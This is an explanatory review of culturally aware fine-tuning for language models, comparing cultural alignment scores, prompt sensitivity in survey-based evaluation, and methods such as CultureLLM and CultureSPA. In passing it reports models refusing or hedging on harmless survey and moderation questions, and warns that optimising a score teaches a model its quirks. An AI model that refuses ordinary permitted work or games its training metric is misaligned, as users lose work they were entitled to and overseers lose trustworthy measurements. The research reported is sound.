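# Culturally aware fine-tuning: alignment scores, balanced training data and the risk of stereotyped models

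## Cultural alignment and how it is scored

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it. If a user asks one how important religion is in life, it will usually give an answer that is closer to the views of some populations than others. *Cultural alignment* is how closely a model's answers match those of a given population. *Culturally aware fine-tuning* is further training meant to improve that match for one or more populations. A *cultural alignment score* is any number that measures cultural alignment. Some projects use the score only to test the finished model, while others also use it to select the training data or train the model directly to raise it. The choice of score therefore matters, and the common scores disagree with one another more than one might expect.

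### What counts as a culture

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, define culture broadly as the way of life that a group shares and that sets it apart from other groups, from food, clothing and places of worship to beliefs and customs. But they measure it much more narrowly, treating 18 countries as 18 cultures, asking every question in English and looking only at survey answers. Most studies in the field do something similar, though some use languages instead of countries to represent cultures.

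The practical reason is that the human answers come sorted by country. Most of them come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a research project that has interviewed people around the world about their values and beliefs since 1981. Its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, had 94,728 participants from 64 countries or territories, according to *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which turns the survey into a test for language models. Interviewers asked everyone 290 questions, and most answers are a number on a short scale, for example from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). These numbers are easy to compare with a model's output, but using them reduces "culture" to the opinions that people gave an interviewer some years ago.

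A model has no nationality, so researchers often give it a *persona*, a short description of a person (such as their country, age, sex and education), and have it answer as that person. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses 63 personas from three countries. The paper cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which such attributes explained under 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. Two women of the same age, education and country still disagree about many things, so an alignment score needs some way to handle that disagreement.

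### Why models lean towards some populations

Models prompted without a persona tend to reflect Western values. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, came closest to certain North American and European countries. In a well-known 2024 experiment, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which condenses ten survey questions into two axes, one from survival to self-expression and one from traditional to secular values. All five sat near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the experiment in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* with twelve models from several regions and could place ten. All ten were in the self-expressive half, including four from Chinese companies. Czolgowski and Iyasele likewise found no model that fitted its home country best. Of all the pairings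 of model and country they tested, the Chinese-built Qwen3-4B and the Chinese population had the worst fit.

The usual explanation is the training text, most of which is English. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) cites work by Kazemi and colleagues, who tested how well GPT-4o reflects the values of different societies and found error rates about five times higher for languages with few digital resources than for languages with many. Another possible cause is later training, in which developers adjust a model to the preferences of people who rate its answers. If most raters come from WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), the model learns their preferences. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Rozado that is consistent with this. Chat models in that study showed political leanings after fine-tuning, while the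 versions from before fine-tuning were comparatively neutral.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text fully explains the lean. One of their models, AceGPT-7B, had received further training on Arabic text, but it refused to answer the question on national pride and so could not be placed on the map. When they substituted a neutral value for the missing answer as a rough check, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They suspect that the test, a list of only ten questions in English, also contributes to the lean. Their suspicion seems fair, but AceGPT is a single small model, and they questioned every model in English, even those built for Arabic or Chinese. Their data therefore cannot separate what a model has learned from the effect of the test's language, and the cause of the lean is much less well established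 than the lean itself.

### How far naming a country helps

The easiest correction is to mention the country in the prompt. In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* on four large models whose developers have since released newer ones. They used 101 questions from the WVS and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt or Spanish in Mexico. They asked each question in four ways: in the local language with no country named, after the user's remark "I am from" the country, with an instruction to answer as if from the country, and as a request to predict how someone from the country would answer. They scored the gap between the model's answer and the human answers from 0 (an exact match) to 1. The table gives the gap for the model's plain English answer, then for the new prompt.

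| Model | Local language only | User names own country | Model answers as a persona | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 → 0.341 | 0.343 → 0.336 | 0.344 → 0.313 | 0.343 → 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 → 0.319 | 0.310 → 0.292 | 0.311 → 0.291 | 0.312 → 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 → 0.348 | 0.362 → 0.324 | 0.368 → 0.309 | 0.366 → 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 → 0.345 | 0.317 → 0.324 | 0.317 → 0.297 | 0.317 → 0.283 |

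At best, naming the country closed about a fifth of the gap, and for Claude only about 6%. Changing only the language slightly widened the gap for three of the four models. Asking a model for a prediction worked better than asking it to play a role, except with Claude, where the wording hardly mattered. Gemini's figure for predictions excludes the 21% of questions on which it refused, hedged or gave no usable answer. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain answers by 0.261 on average, but the net improvement was only 0.073.

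The gains were largest for countries whose answers differ from the English-speaking default on several visible matters at once, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain, and Qwen's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its plain answers. By topic, religion and science improved most (0.187 for GPT-5.4), while trust in institutions and democracy often improved little or got worse. For instance, GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high institutional trust that people in China report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models can retrieve a "coarse but directionally useful cultural schema". Fine-tuning has to improve on what prompting can already retrieve, so comparing a fine-tuned model only with an unprompted one is too easy a test.

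### The training methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training of a finished model on example questions with the desired answers. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired answer more probable. Training on individual respondents' answers moves the model towards the spread of opinion in a group, while training on only the majority answer moves it towards that one answer.

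*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to train. It keeps the original weights fixed, trains two small matrices, and adds their product to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, it trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Xu and colleagues used it, as did Czolgowski and Iyasele.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting too far from it.

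A *reward model* grades answers, and its grades are used to train another model. Developers usually train the reward model on human ratings or comparisons, and it can then grade any number of new answers without further human work.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is one way to use such grades. The model produces several answers to one question, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward can come from a reward model or a formula. If the formula is an alignment score, the model will learn the score's quirks as well as what the researchers wanted to teach.

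### Three scores

Xu and colleagues compare the model with each country's *majority answer*, the answer that more respondents give than any other. They use the score to evaluate CultureSPA, their method of fine-tuning a model on its own answers where naming a country changed them. If aᵢ is a country's majority answer to question i, rᵢ is the model's answer, and D is the largest distance that the answer scales allow, the score is

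S = 100 × (1 − √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²) / D)

A model that gives the majority answer every time scores 100. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-3 averaged 66.2 across the 18 countries when the prompt named the country, with scores ranging from 60.1 for Kenya to 73.2 for Canada.

The *normalised Wasserstein distance* compares whole distributions of answers. One can picture the two distributions as piles of sand along the answer scale: the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving more sand or moving it further costs more. For a scale with K points, let F(k) be the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and G(k) the same share for the model. Then

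W = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result. Zhao and colleagues chose this distance because common alternatives ignore the order of the options. If everybody answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 is much closer than one that always answers 10, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ, is the same for both.

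*Soft accuracy* takes respondents one at a time and gives partial credit for a near miss. If respondent j answered yⱼ and the model, given that person's persona, answered rⱼ, then over n respondents

A = (1 / n) × Σⱼ (1 − |yⱼ − rⱼ| / (K − 1))

An exact match scores 1 and an answer at the opposite end of the scale scores 0. On a four-point scale, an answer one step away scores two thirds.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these scores can be. On a four-point scale, 10% of people answer 1, 20% answer 2, 30% answer 3 and 40% answer 4, and the persona doesn't help predict which answer a person gives. One model always answers 4, another always answers 3, and a third gives each answer as often as people do.

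| Model's behaviour | Majority score (higher is better) | Normalised Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | Soft accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always 3 | 67 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Same shares as the people | 67 on average | 0 | 0.64 |

The 0.33 comes from the cumulative shares at the first three options. These are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for people, and all zero for the model that always answers 4. The differences add up to 1, and dividing by K − 1 = 3 gives 0.33. Always answering 3 scores highest on soft accuracy because 3 is the median of people's answers, and the median has the smallest average distance from those answers. The faithful model scores lowest on soft accuracy because its random answer is often 1 when the person chose 4, or the reverse.

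A model that always gives the same answer can therefore beat a faithful model on both the majority score and soft accuracy, although the answer that scores best differs between the two. Only the Wasserstein distance ranks the faithful model first. Unless the personas carry real information about individuals, training a model to raise soft accuracy will teach it to give the median answer every time, and the score will rise while the disagreement within the group disappears from its answers. Some studies therefore report additional measures, such as the spread ratio (the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers). *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a measure of cultural diversity alongside alignment.

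The same arithmetic applies to Wedgwood and colleagues' results, because they compared a single answer per question with the whole distribution of human answers. On a question with the shares above, no single answer could bring the gap below 0.27. Part of the gap that remained after prompting therefore comes from disagreement among people, which one answer cannot match however much the model has learned about the country.

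Even the Wasserstein distance compares answers one question at a time, but people's opinions on different questions are related. People who want a larger role for religion, for example, may also tend to hold particular views on mothers and work. Libovický measured whether models reproduce these links by comparing the correlations between answers. The set-up that came closest to American averages, a small Mistral model that reasoned before answering, was 1.62 away from the American pattern of correlations, while human populations differed from one another by only 0.64 to 0.95. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues for similar reasons that evaluations should examine the correlations between questions as well as the answers to each one.

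### How steady the scores are

All of these formulas assume that a model has a stable answer to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the best-known challenge to that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. For 180 questions from the WVS and Pew Research Center surveys, they reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, yet answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

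In another, indirect test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated them as a recruiter might. When the models were asked for reasons before rating, their preference between long-term and short-term orientation changed a lot (an effect of 0.770), but their preference on attitudes to hierarchy hardly changed (0.015).

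Khan and colleagues ran two further experiments. In the first, they grouped countries by a few of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, and found that these groups predicted the grouping on all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from one or two dimensions, whether the answers come from people or models. In the second, they told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a ready-made prompt, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people of different countries. With an optimised prompt, it was 1.94 times. Part of that ratio may be an artefact, because a country's entry summarises many people and, if it is an average, will sit nearer the middle of the scale than a model's single choice.

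Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that forced a choice between two options. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of nationalities with a four-point scale. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries, and the ranking disappeared.

Later work on the WVS supports this. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran 167,400 simulated interviews with nine models and 62 questions. Every model chose an option more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first, with increases from 5% to about 2,000%. Libovický found that the method of drawing answers from a model matters as much. The mean squared difference between his Mistral model's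 answers and American averages was 0.022 when the model reasoned first and he sampled its answers at random, which is about as much as Western countries differ from each other. The difference was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran, when the model always chose the most likely next word.

Nguyen and Ahmad divided the noise in a model's answers (from random sampling and from rewording the prompt) by the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, or 42%. That percentage warrants caution, because the ratio also rises when models agree with one another. More worryingly, a friendly or combative prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

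Giving a model a persona does not stop the format of a question from affecting its answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models under five personas. For a substantial share of items, changes that did not affect the meaning, such as labelling the options with letters instead of numbers, accounted for more of the variation in answers than the personas did.

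Defenders of survey scores mostly argue that the instability is real but smaller than it looks. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), which predates Khan and colleagues' paper, found large models relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, and about as inconsistent as its human participants. According to *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of a prompt produced conflicting answers on 56.3% of WVS questions, but on 95.5% of them more than half of the answers fell on the same option or a neighbouring one. Hua and colleagues, cited by Schwager and colleagues, object that strict ways of reading a model's output exaggerate its sensitivity. Larger models are also more stable. In Rupprecht and colleagues' test, reversing the options left Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers entirely unchanged on 69% of questions, and the smallest Llama model's answers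 entirely unchanged on none. Khan and colleagues write that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". They ask researchers to register their designs in advance and to try to break their own results. Libovický recommends letting the model reason, drawing dozens of samples and reporting several measures.

Another defence is to change the questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, but decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios in which both options are defensible. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the topic, role, language or randomness setting changed, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. This is probably the best evidence that there is something stable to measure. However,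 the order of the options was fixed in the main test, and no people answered the scenarios, so the ranking cannot show which model is closest to any population. The stable ranking is also of limited use to anyone who fine-tunes a model for one country, because they need to measure an absolute distance before and after training, and the absolute scores shifted. At a minimum, they have to keep the wording, option order and sampling identical in both measurements, and check that the gain also appears in a second format.

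## One model per culture or one for all

In the earliest designs, researchers measured how well a model fitted a culture only after training it, so the score did not influence what the model learned. Two of these designs, CultureLLM and CultureSPA, date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date, but later researchers still reuse their data and methods. Anyone in the field has to choose between *separate tuning*, which trains one model for each culture, and *joint tuning*, which trains a single model on the data of all cultures and relies on the prompt to specify the culture. The two projects gave opposite answers on which to use.

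### CultureLLM: fifty survey questions, reworded

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) designed *CultureLLM* to be a method that ordinary researchers could afford. They picked 50 of the 294 questions in the WVS, on seven topics including migration, religion, security and elections, and rewrote each one as an instruction to choose a numbered option. They defined nine cultures by language and took the target answers from real respondents. The "Arabic" answer is the average for Jordan and Iraq, and the "Spanish" answer is the average for Mexico and Argentina.

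Fifty examples are very few. Training on them alone helped with some tasks and hurt with others, so the researchers multiplied the questions and left the answers as they were:

1. GPT-4 rewrites each question several times, changing the sentence structure but not the meaning.
2. A filter compares each new sentence with the original, using numerical representations from an older language model called BERT. It discards sentences with a similarity of 0.8 or less, where 1 means identical, and five sentences per question remain.
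3. A program marks words in each sentence that could change, such as nouns and adjectives, and GPT-4 suggests synonyms that fit the context.
4. The new sentences go through the filter again, which leaves two versions of each.

This yields 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new examples per culture. Fifty people who had studied English compared 100 of the new questions with the originals and rated their similarity in meaning at 4.60 out of 5 on average. But the filter is not strict. One of the paper's own examples changes the goal of making one's parents proud to "the hope to bring vanity to my parents", and the training data would pair that sentence with the answer people gave about pride.

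Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service for about $6 per model. They made nine separate models and one joint model, CultureLLM-One. The same question has a different desired answer in each culture, so every example for the joint model starts with a line that identifies it as, for instance, an Arabic chatbot.

In most of the tests, the models read 68,607 texts from 59 collections in nine languages and decided whether each was offensive, hateful, spam or something similar. Li and colleagues reasoned that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour, so a model that has learned a culture's values should be better at recognising what offends people there. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed offensive texts and false alarms. On average, the separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and were about level with GPT-4, while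 the joint model beat GPT-3.5 by just over 4%. Li and colleagues suggest that the joint model did worse because data from different cultures got mixed up in it. On a handful of tasks, the advantage of separate tuning was small for Chinese (0.547 against 0.536) and larger for Arabic (0.618 against 0.555) and Korean (0.646 against 0.561).

It's not obvious why training on opinions about parents, immigrants and elections should help a model recognise Chinese spam. The examples in the paper suggest that part of the gain may come from learning to commit to an answer. GPT-3.5 often replied that it could not judge a sentence without context, or appealed for respect and kindness, while the fine-tuned models gave a plain verdict. Several hundred examples of picking one option could teach a model to do this, whatever the answers are. Training on the same questions with another country's answers would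 test whether the cultural content also matters. Decisiveness alone doesn't easily explain why the separate models beat the joint one, since both had the same kind of practice. The gain was also fragile. Performance fell when the researchers used 1,000 generated examples instead of 500, and with Llama-2-70B as the starting model the average gain was only 2.17%.

The follow-up project tried to make the training data more varied. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write conversations about survey questions between an English speaker called Lily and a delegate from another culture, such as Abdul. The prompt includes how people in the delegate's culture answered the question, and the conversation adds reasons and further opinions. The researchers turned 4,100 survey answers into 41,000 training examples, using GPT-4 to extract the delegates' opinions and then filtering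 out irrelevant, contradictory and repetitive ones. They argued that a single model would face conflicts between cultures, so they trained a separate model for each of eight cultures. These models beat GPT-4 at content moderation for five cultures and came close for the other three. Their answers to a questionnaire by Hofstede were also closer to national profiles than GPT-4's were. In a test with 24 learners, those who talked to the fine-tuned models then filled in that questionnaire more accurately than those who talked to GPT-4, but only two people studied each culture with each model.

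### CultureSPA: a model that learns from its own answers

CultureLLM and CulturePark both need real survey answers from every culture they cover. Xu and colleagues asked whether a model could do without them, since it must already have learned a lot about many countries from its training text. Their method, CultureSPA ("self-pluralising culture alignment"), has four steps.

In the first step, Llama-3-8B writes new survey questions based on 260 WVS questions on 13 topics. Each prompt contains five questions on one topic, three from the WVS and two written by the model, with an instruction to write another that is clearly different. Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 questions per topic and removed 153 faulty ones in total, which left 12,847. GPT-4o rated 88.5% of a sample of 260 of these as complete, well-formed and on topic.

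In the second step, the same model answers every question 19 times. Once, the prompt describes it as a real person with their own values and mentions no culture. The other 18 times, the prompt gives it the cultural background of one of 18 countries.

The third step compares the model's answers with and without a named country. If the answers are the same, the researchers discard that pair of question and country; otherwise they keep the question with the answer for that country. They kept 62,127 of about 231,000 pairs, or 27%. Naming an Asian or African country changed the answer more often than naming a Western one, and naming the United States changed it least often, which fits the Western lean of models without a persona. Answers to questions on religion, security, corruption and the economy changed most.

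In the fourth step, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs with LoRA, using the same prompt with the country's name. They train one joint model on all 62,127 examples and a separate model for each country, with an average of about 3,450 examples per country.

A model can learn from answers it already gives because the training data includes only some of them. In that data, naming a country always leads to an answer that differs from the model's default, whereas before training this happened about a quarter of the time. The model probably learns to give the country's name more weight, which would improve its answers where its idea of the country is better than its default and worsen them where it is not as good.

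Xu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt, which asks the model to consider how the culture resembles three others and differs from three more. For China, the prompt lists Russia, Ukraine and Ethiopia as similar, and Brazil, New Zealand and Britain as different. The model's answers changed more often with this prompt and gave a second training set of 77,086 examples.

### How much the score improved

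The evaluation used the majority score from the previous section, on which 100 means that the model always gives a country's most common answer. The table shows the joint model's averages over the 18 countries.

| Prompt during the test | Untuned | Tuned on answers to the plain prompt | Tuned on answers to the comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt naming the country | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
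| Comparison prompt | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Plain prompt and five real survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Comparison prompt and five real survey answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

These gains are small. With no country in the prompt, the model scored 62.29. Naming the country added 3.9 points and fine-tuning added another 1.1, which reduced the remaining distance from the majority answers by about 3%. The untuned model with the comparison prompt (67.50) did slightly better than the basic tuned model with the plain prompt (67.29), so a better prompt alone improved the score as much as fine-tuning did.

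The method reached its highest score, 69.11, only when the prompt also contained five real answers from the country in question, taken from the WVS questions worded most like the test question. In that setup, the method does depend on survey data from people. The untuned model scored 67.66 with the same prompt, so fine-tuning added about 1.5 points.

The results also differed between countries. With the plain prompt, the basic version gained 2.6 points for Kenya but lost 1.5 for Ethiopia, and the scores for Germany, China and New Zealand fell a little too. Xu and colleagues write that the improvement is more stable for underrepresented cultures, especially African ones. Their figures support this for the version tuned on answers to the comparison prompt, where the four African countries gained 2.8 points on average, against 1.8 for all 18 countries. They don't support it for the basic version,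 where the African countries gained 1.0 point, slightly less than the overall average.

A second model, Mistral-7B, improved more, from 61.7 to 65.6. This is the best evidence that the method does something useful. But the largest gains were for Britain (9.1 points) and Germany (8.7), where the untuned Mistral had done surprisingly badly, rather than for the countries the method is mainly meant to help.

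The 260 questions used to generate the training data are also the ones used in the test. This overlap is less of a problem than it sounds, because the training data contain the model's own answers, not those of the survey's respondents. Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with only one seed question per topic, 13 in all, and the score was practically the same (67.28), so close resemblance to the test questions probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the test covers only the topics and multiple-choice format used in training, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test open conversation. The score also counts only majority answers, so it would rise just as much if the model's answers no longer reflected any disagreement within a country.

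### Whether changed answers are more accurate

The argument for CultureSPA depends on its third step. Xu and colleagues argue that a model's answers are more likely to reflect bias if they stay the same whatever the country, and more likely to represent the culture accurately if they readily change. To test this, they trained the model on three sets of equal size, one with only changed answers, one with only unchanged answers, and one with a random sample of both.

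Training on unchanged answers improved the score only for countries the model already fitted well, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and clearly lowered it for countries in Asia and Africa. Random answers raised the score across regions. Changed answers worked best, especially for countries the model had fitted badly before. Practice with the format alone can't explain these results, since all three sets offered the same practice.

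This result does not show that changed answers are more accurate than unchanged ones. Training on unchanged answers teaches the model that a country's name makes no difference, which would hurt the scores of countries far from the model's default even if every answer were correct. Many unchanged answers may well be correct. If people nearly everywhere say that family is very important, a good model should say so for every country, but CultureSPA would discard the question. Xu and colleagues also could not check the training answers directly, because nobody has put the generated questions to people in the 18 countries.

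Their figures do support a weaker claim. Naming the country raised the score from 62.29 to 66.22, and the whole rise must have come from WVS questions on which the answer changed, since the others contributed the same amount to both scores. On average, then, the changed answers were closer to the majority than the default answers they replaced. If the same holds for the generated questions, the training data are better than the model's defaults. They can still contain many errors, and some changes will have gone in the wrong direction or too far.

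Stereotypes can enter here. Suppose Llama wrongly predicts that nearly all Kenyans would side with religion in any conflict with science. If its default answer is different, the mistaken answer passes the selection, and training reinforces it. A prediction that Kenyans would give the default answer would not pass. The selection therefore favours whatever the model predicts is distinctive about a country, true or not, and no step compares these predictions with evidence from people. Wedgwood and colleagues found that much larger models have only a coarse picture of most countries, so there is little reason to trust an 8-billion-parameter model on the details.

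Xu and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They calculated how similar the answers for each pair of countries were, and compared the resulting pattern with the pattern in the WVS. The correlation was 0.87 for the untuned model and 0.92 for the model tuned on answers to the comparison prompt. The untuned model's answers for unrelated countries had been too similar, and tuning separated them better. However, the WVS pattern consists largely of two clusters, one of North America, Western Europe and Oceania and one of all other countries. A model that could only roughly distinguish these two clusters would reproduce much of the pattern. Later studies, covered in a section below, measured directly whether fine-tuning reduces the differences between cultures.

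### What happened when others reused the data

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, tried the data or recipes of all three projects on newer models, with 1,000 examples for each of 15 cultures. They compared the results with those of an untuned model given a one-line role-play prompt, which says it is a chatbot that knows the country's culture well. The figures are averages over tests of cultural knowledge, conversation and survey answers.

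| Model | Untuned | Untuned with role-play prompt | CultureLLM data | CulturePark data | CultureSPA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.18 | 59.44 | 58.32 | 56.57 | 56.83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.76 | 68.62 | 68.14 | 68.67 | 68.48 |

With Qwen, the role-play prompt did better than all three datasets. With Gemma, only CulturePark beat the prompt, by 0.05. Yao and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were presenting a competing dataset, which did better than the prompt on both models. But two of them, Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, had also worked on CultureLLM and CulturePark. CultureSPA may have been at a disadvantage, because the original CultureSPA used over three times as many examples per country.

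Yao and colleagues suspect that the three older datasets, all derived from the WVS, look good mainly on the WVS because of leakage and overfitting. Their figures only partly support this. With Qwen, CultureLLM beat the role-play prompt on the WVS (65.49 against 64.96) but fell behind it on the harder test of cultural knowledge. CultureSPA and CulturePark, however, fell behind the prompt even on the WVS. A simpler reading is that these datasets add little to what a decent prompt can already get out of a newer model.

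### Joint or separate tuning

CultureLLM favoured tuning a separate model for each culture, while CultureSPA favoured tuning one model for all of them. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches using different amounts of their data. They used the plain prompt throughout, and the untuned model scored 66.22 with it.

| Share of the training data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
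| Separate tuning | 66.19 | 65.75 | 66.23 | 66.44 | 66.75 |
| Joint tuning | 65.52 | 66.47 | 66.56 | 66.63 | 67.29 |

With all the data, joint tuning outperformed separate tuning by 0.54 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many cultures at once learns how they relate to one another. With 20% of the data, separate tuning did better than joint tuning, but both left the model slightly worse than before. Separate tuning needed 80% of the data to clearly outperform the untuned model.

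The gap between the two methods deserves little weight. Doubling the data from 20% to 40% lowered the score for separate tuning by 0.44 points, probably by chance, and the gap at full size is hardly larger than that. The joint model also trains on 18 times as many examples as the average separate model, so it may have benefited simply from more data rather than from the mix of cultures.

A later experiment suggests that the answer depends on the data and the test. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for five cultures, both on plain WVS answers and on data made with CultureLLM's rewording method. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on content moderation and Qwen2.5-7B on questions about cultural knowledge. The table shows the models' F1 scores, averaged over the five cultures.

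| Training data and test | Separate | Joint | Cultures for which joint tuning was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain survey answers, moderation | 43.5 | 39.9 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain survey answers, knowledge | 47.2 | 49.8 | 2 of 5 |
| Reworded questions, moderation | 47.9 | 50.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Reworded questions, knowledge | 53.1 | 54.0 | 3 of 5 |

Joint tuning did better on average in the third row, the opposite result, and this row comes closest to the original CultureLLM experiment. Some results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 15 points on single tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cultures interfere with one another in a joint model, because adding more of them does not always help. They are right that it does not always help, but neither does training on each culture separately.

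Their compromise is to train a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each culture and leave the underlying model unchanged. The model predicts which culture an incoming text belongs to, and the system then switches on the matching adapter, or none if no culture fits. The predictions were right more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but less often for spam, which carries fewer cultural clues. This approach avoids interference but works only if the text reveals the culture, and a user who asks in English for advice about a family quarrel may give no clue.

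Other work suggests that joint tuning usually performs only modestly worse than separate tuning. *CoCoA* (2026) compares ten adapters, one for each language setting, with a single adapter for all ten. On its main measure of cultural bias, where lower is better, the untuned model scored 36.4, the separate adapters 15.2 and the joint adapter 17.2. The joint adapter achieved about 91% of the separate adapters' improvement. On another measure, where 50 means balance, the separate adapters scored 50.3 and the joint one overshot to 56.2. Part of the overshoot came from a setting that suited some languages badly, and interference may account for the rest. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that pooling can help cultures with little data, such as Korean and Bengali, but may hurt others by averaging out what is distinctive about them.

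A separate model for each country therefore has to beat a good prompt first, and then a joint model given the same prompt. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 18 separate models gained half a point over the plain prompt, while the comparison prompt gained 1.3 points with no training. Separate tuning makes most sense where a developer has plenty of data from the country and knows that all users come from there. With little data, pooling is worth trying first, but an average over many countries doesn't show whether it works for any particular one. A developer who wants a model for Ethiopia needs Ethiopian results, ideally from a different test than the one that supplied the training questions.

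Researchers continue to train separate models, partly because LoRA reduces the computation required. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses 22 country-specific versions of Qwen3.5-27B as comparison models, with a separate adapter for each country and dataset. It also points out that training data with one correct answer per question reduce disagreement within a country to a single label. Separate tuning does not solve this problem, because a single-country model learns that label just as a joint model would.

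## Fine-tuning on the groups a model represents worst

CultureLLM and CultureSPA used the score only after training. In their September 2026 study, Czolgowski and Iyasele use it beforehand to choose which groups to train on. They measure how badly a model fits each of 63 demographic groups, fine-tune it on the five it fits worst, and measure all 63 again. One of the two fine-tuned models fit the five chosen groups better afterwards, but it represented another country considerably worse.

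### One question for 63 personas

The groups combine three countries (China, Slovakia and the United States), two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education. Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped nine of the 72 combinations, seven of them American, because fewer than ten people in the WVS matched each one. That left 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American personas.

The only test question is how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Answers differed strongly across the three countries. In China, 52% of respondents answered 1 and the mean was 2.8. The means were 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% answered 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele also considered questions on abortion and homosexuality, but expected models to refuse to answer those more often.

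The tests used three models with downloadable weights: Gemma3-12B from Google, Bielik-11B-v3 from the Polish open-source group SpeakLeash, and Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model answered the question 100 times as each persona, with some randomness in the sampling. The score is the normalised Wasserstein distance between those 100 answers and the answers of the matching people, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows the average scores before fine-tuning.

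| Personas | Bielik-11B (Poland) | Gemma3-12B (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

### No clear advantage at home

None of the three models fits its home population best. Bielik and Gemma are both closest to the Chinese personas, while Qwen is furthest from them.

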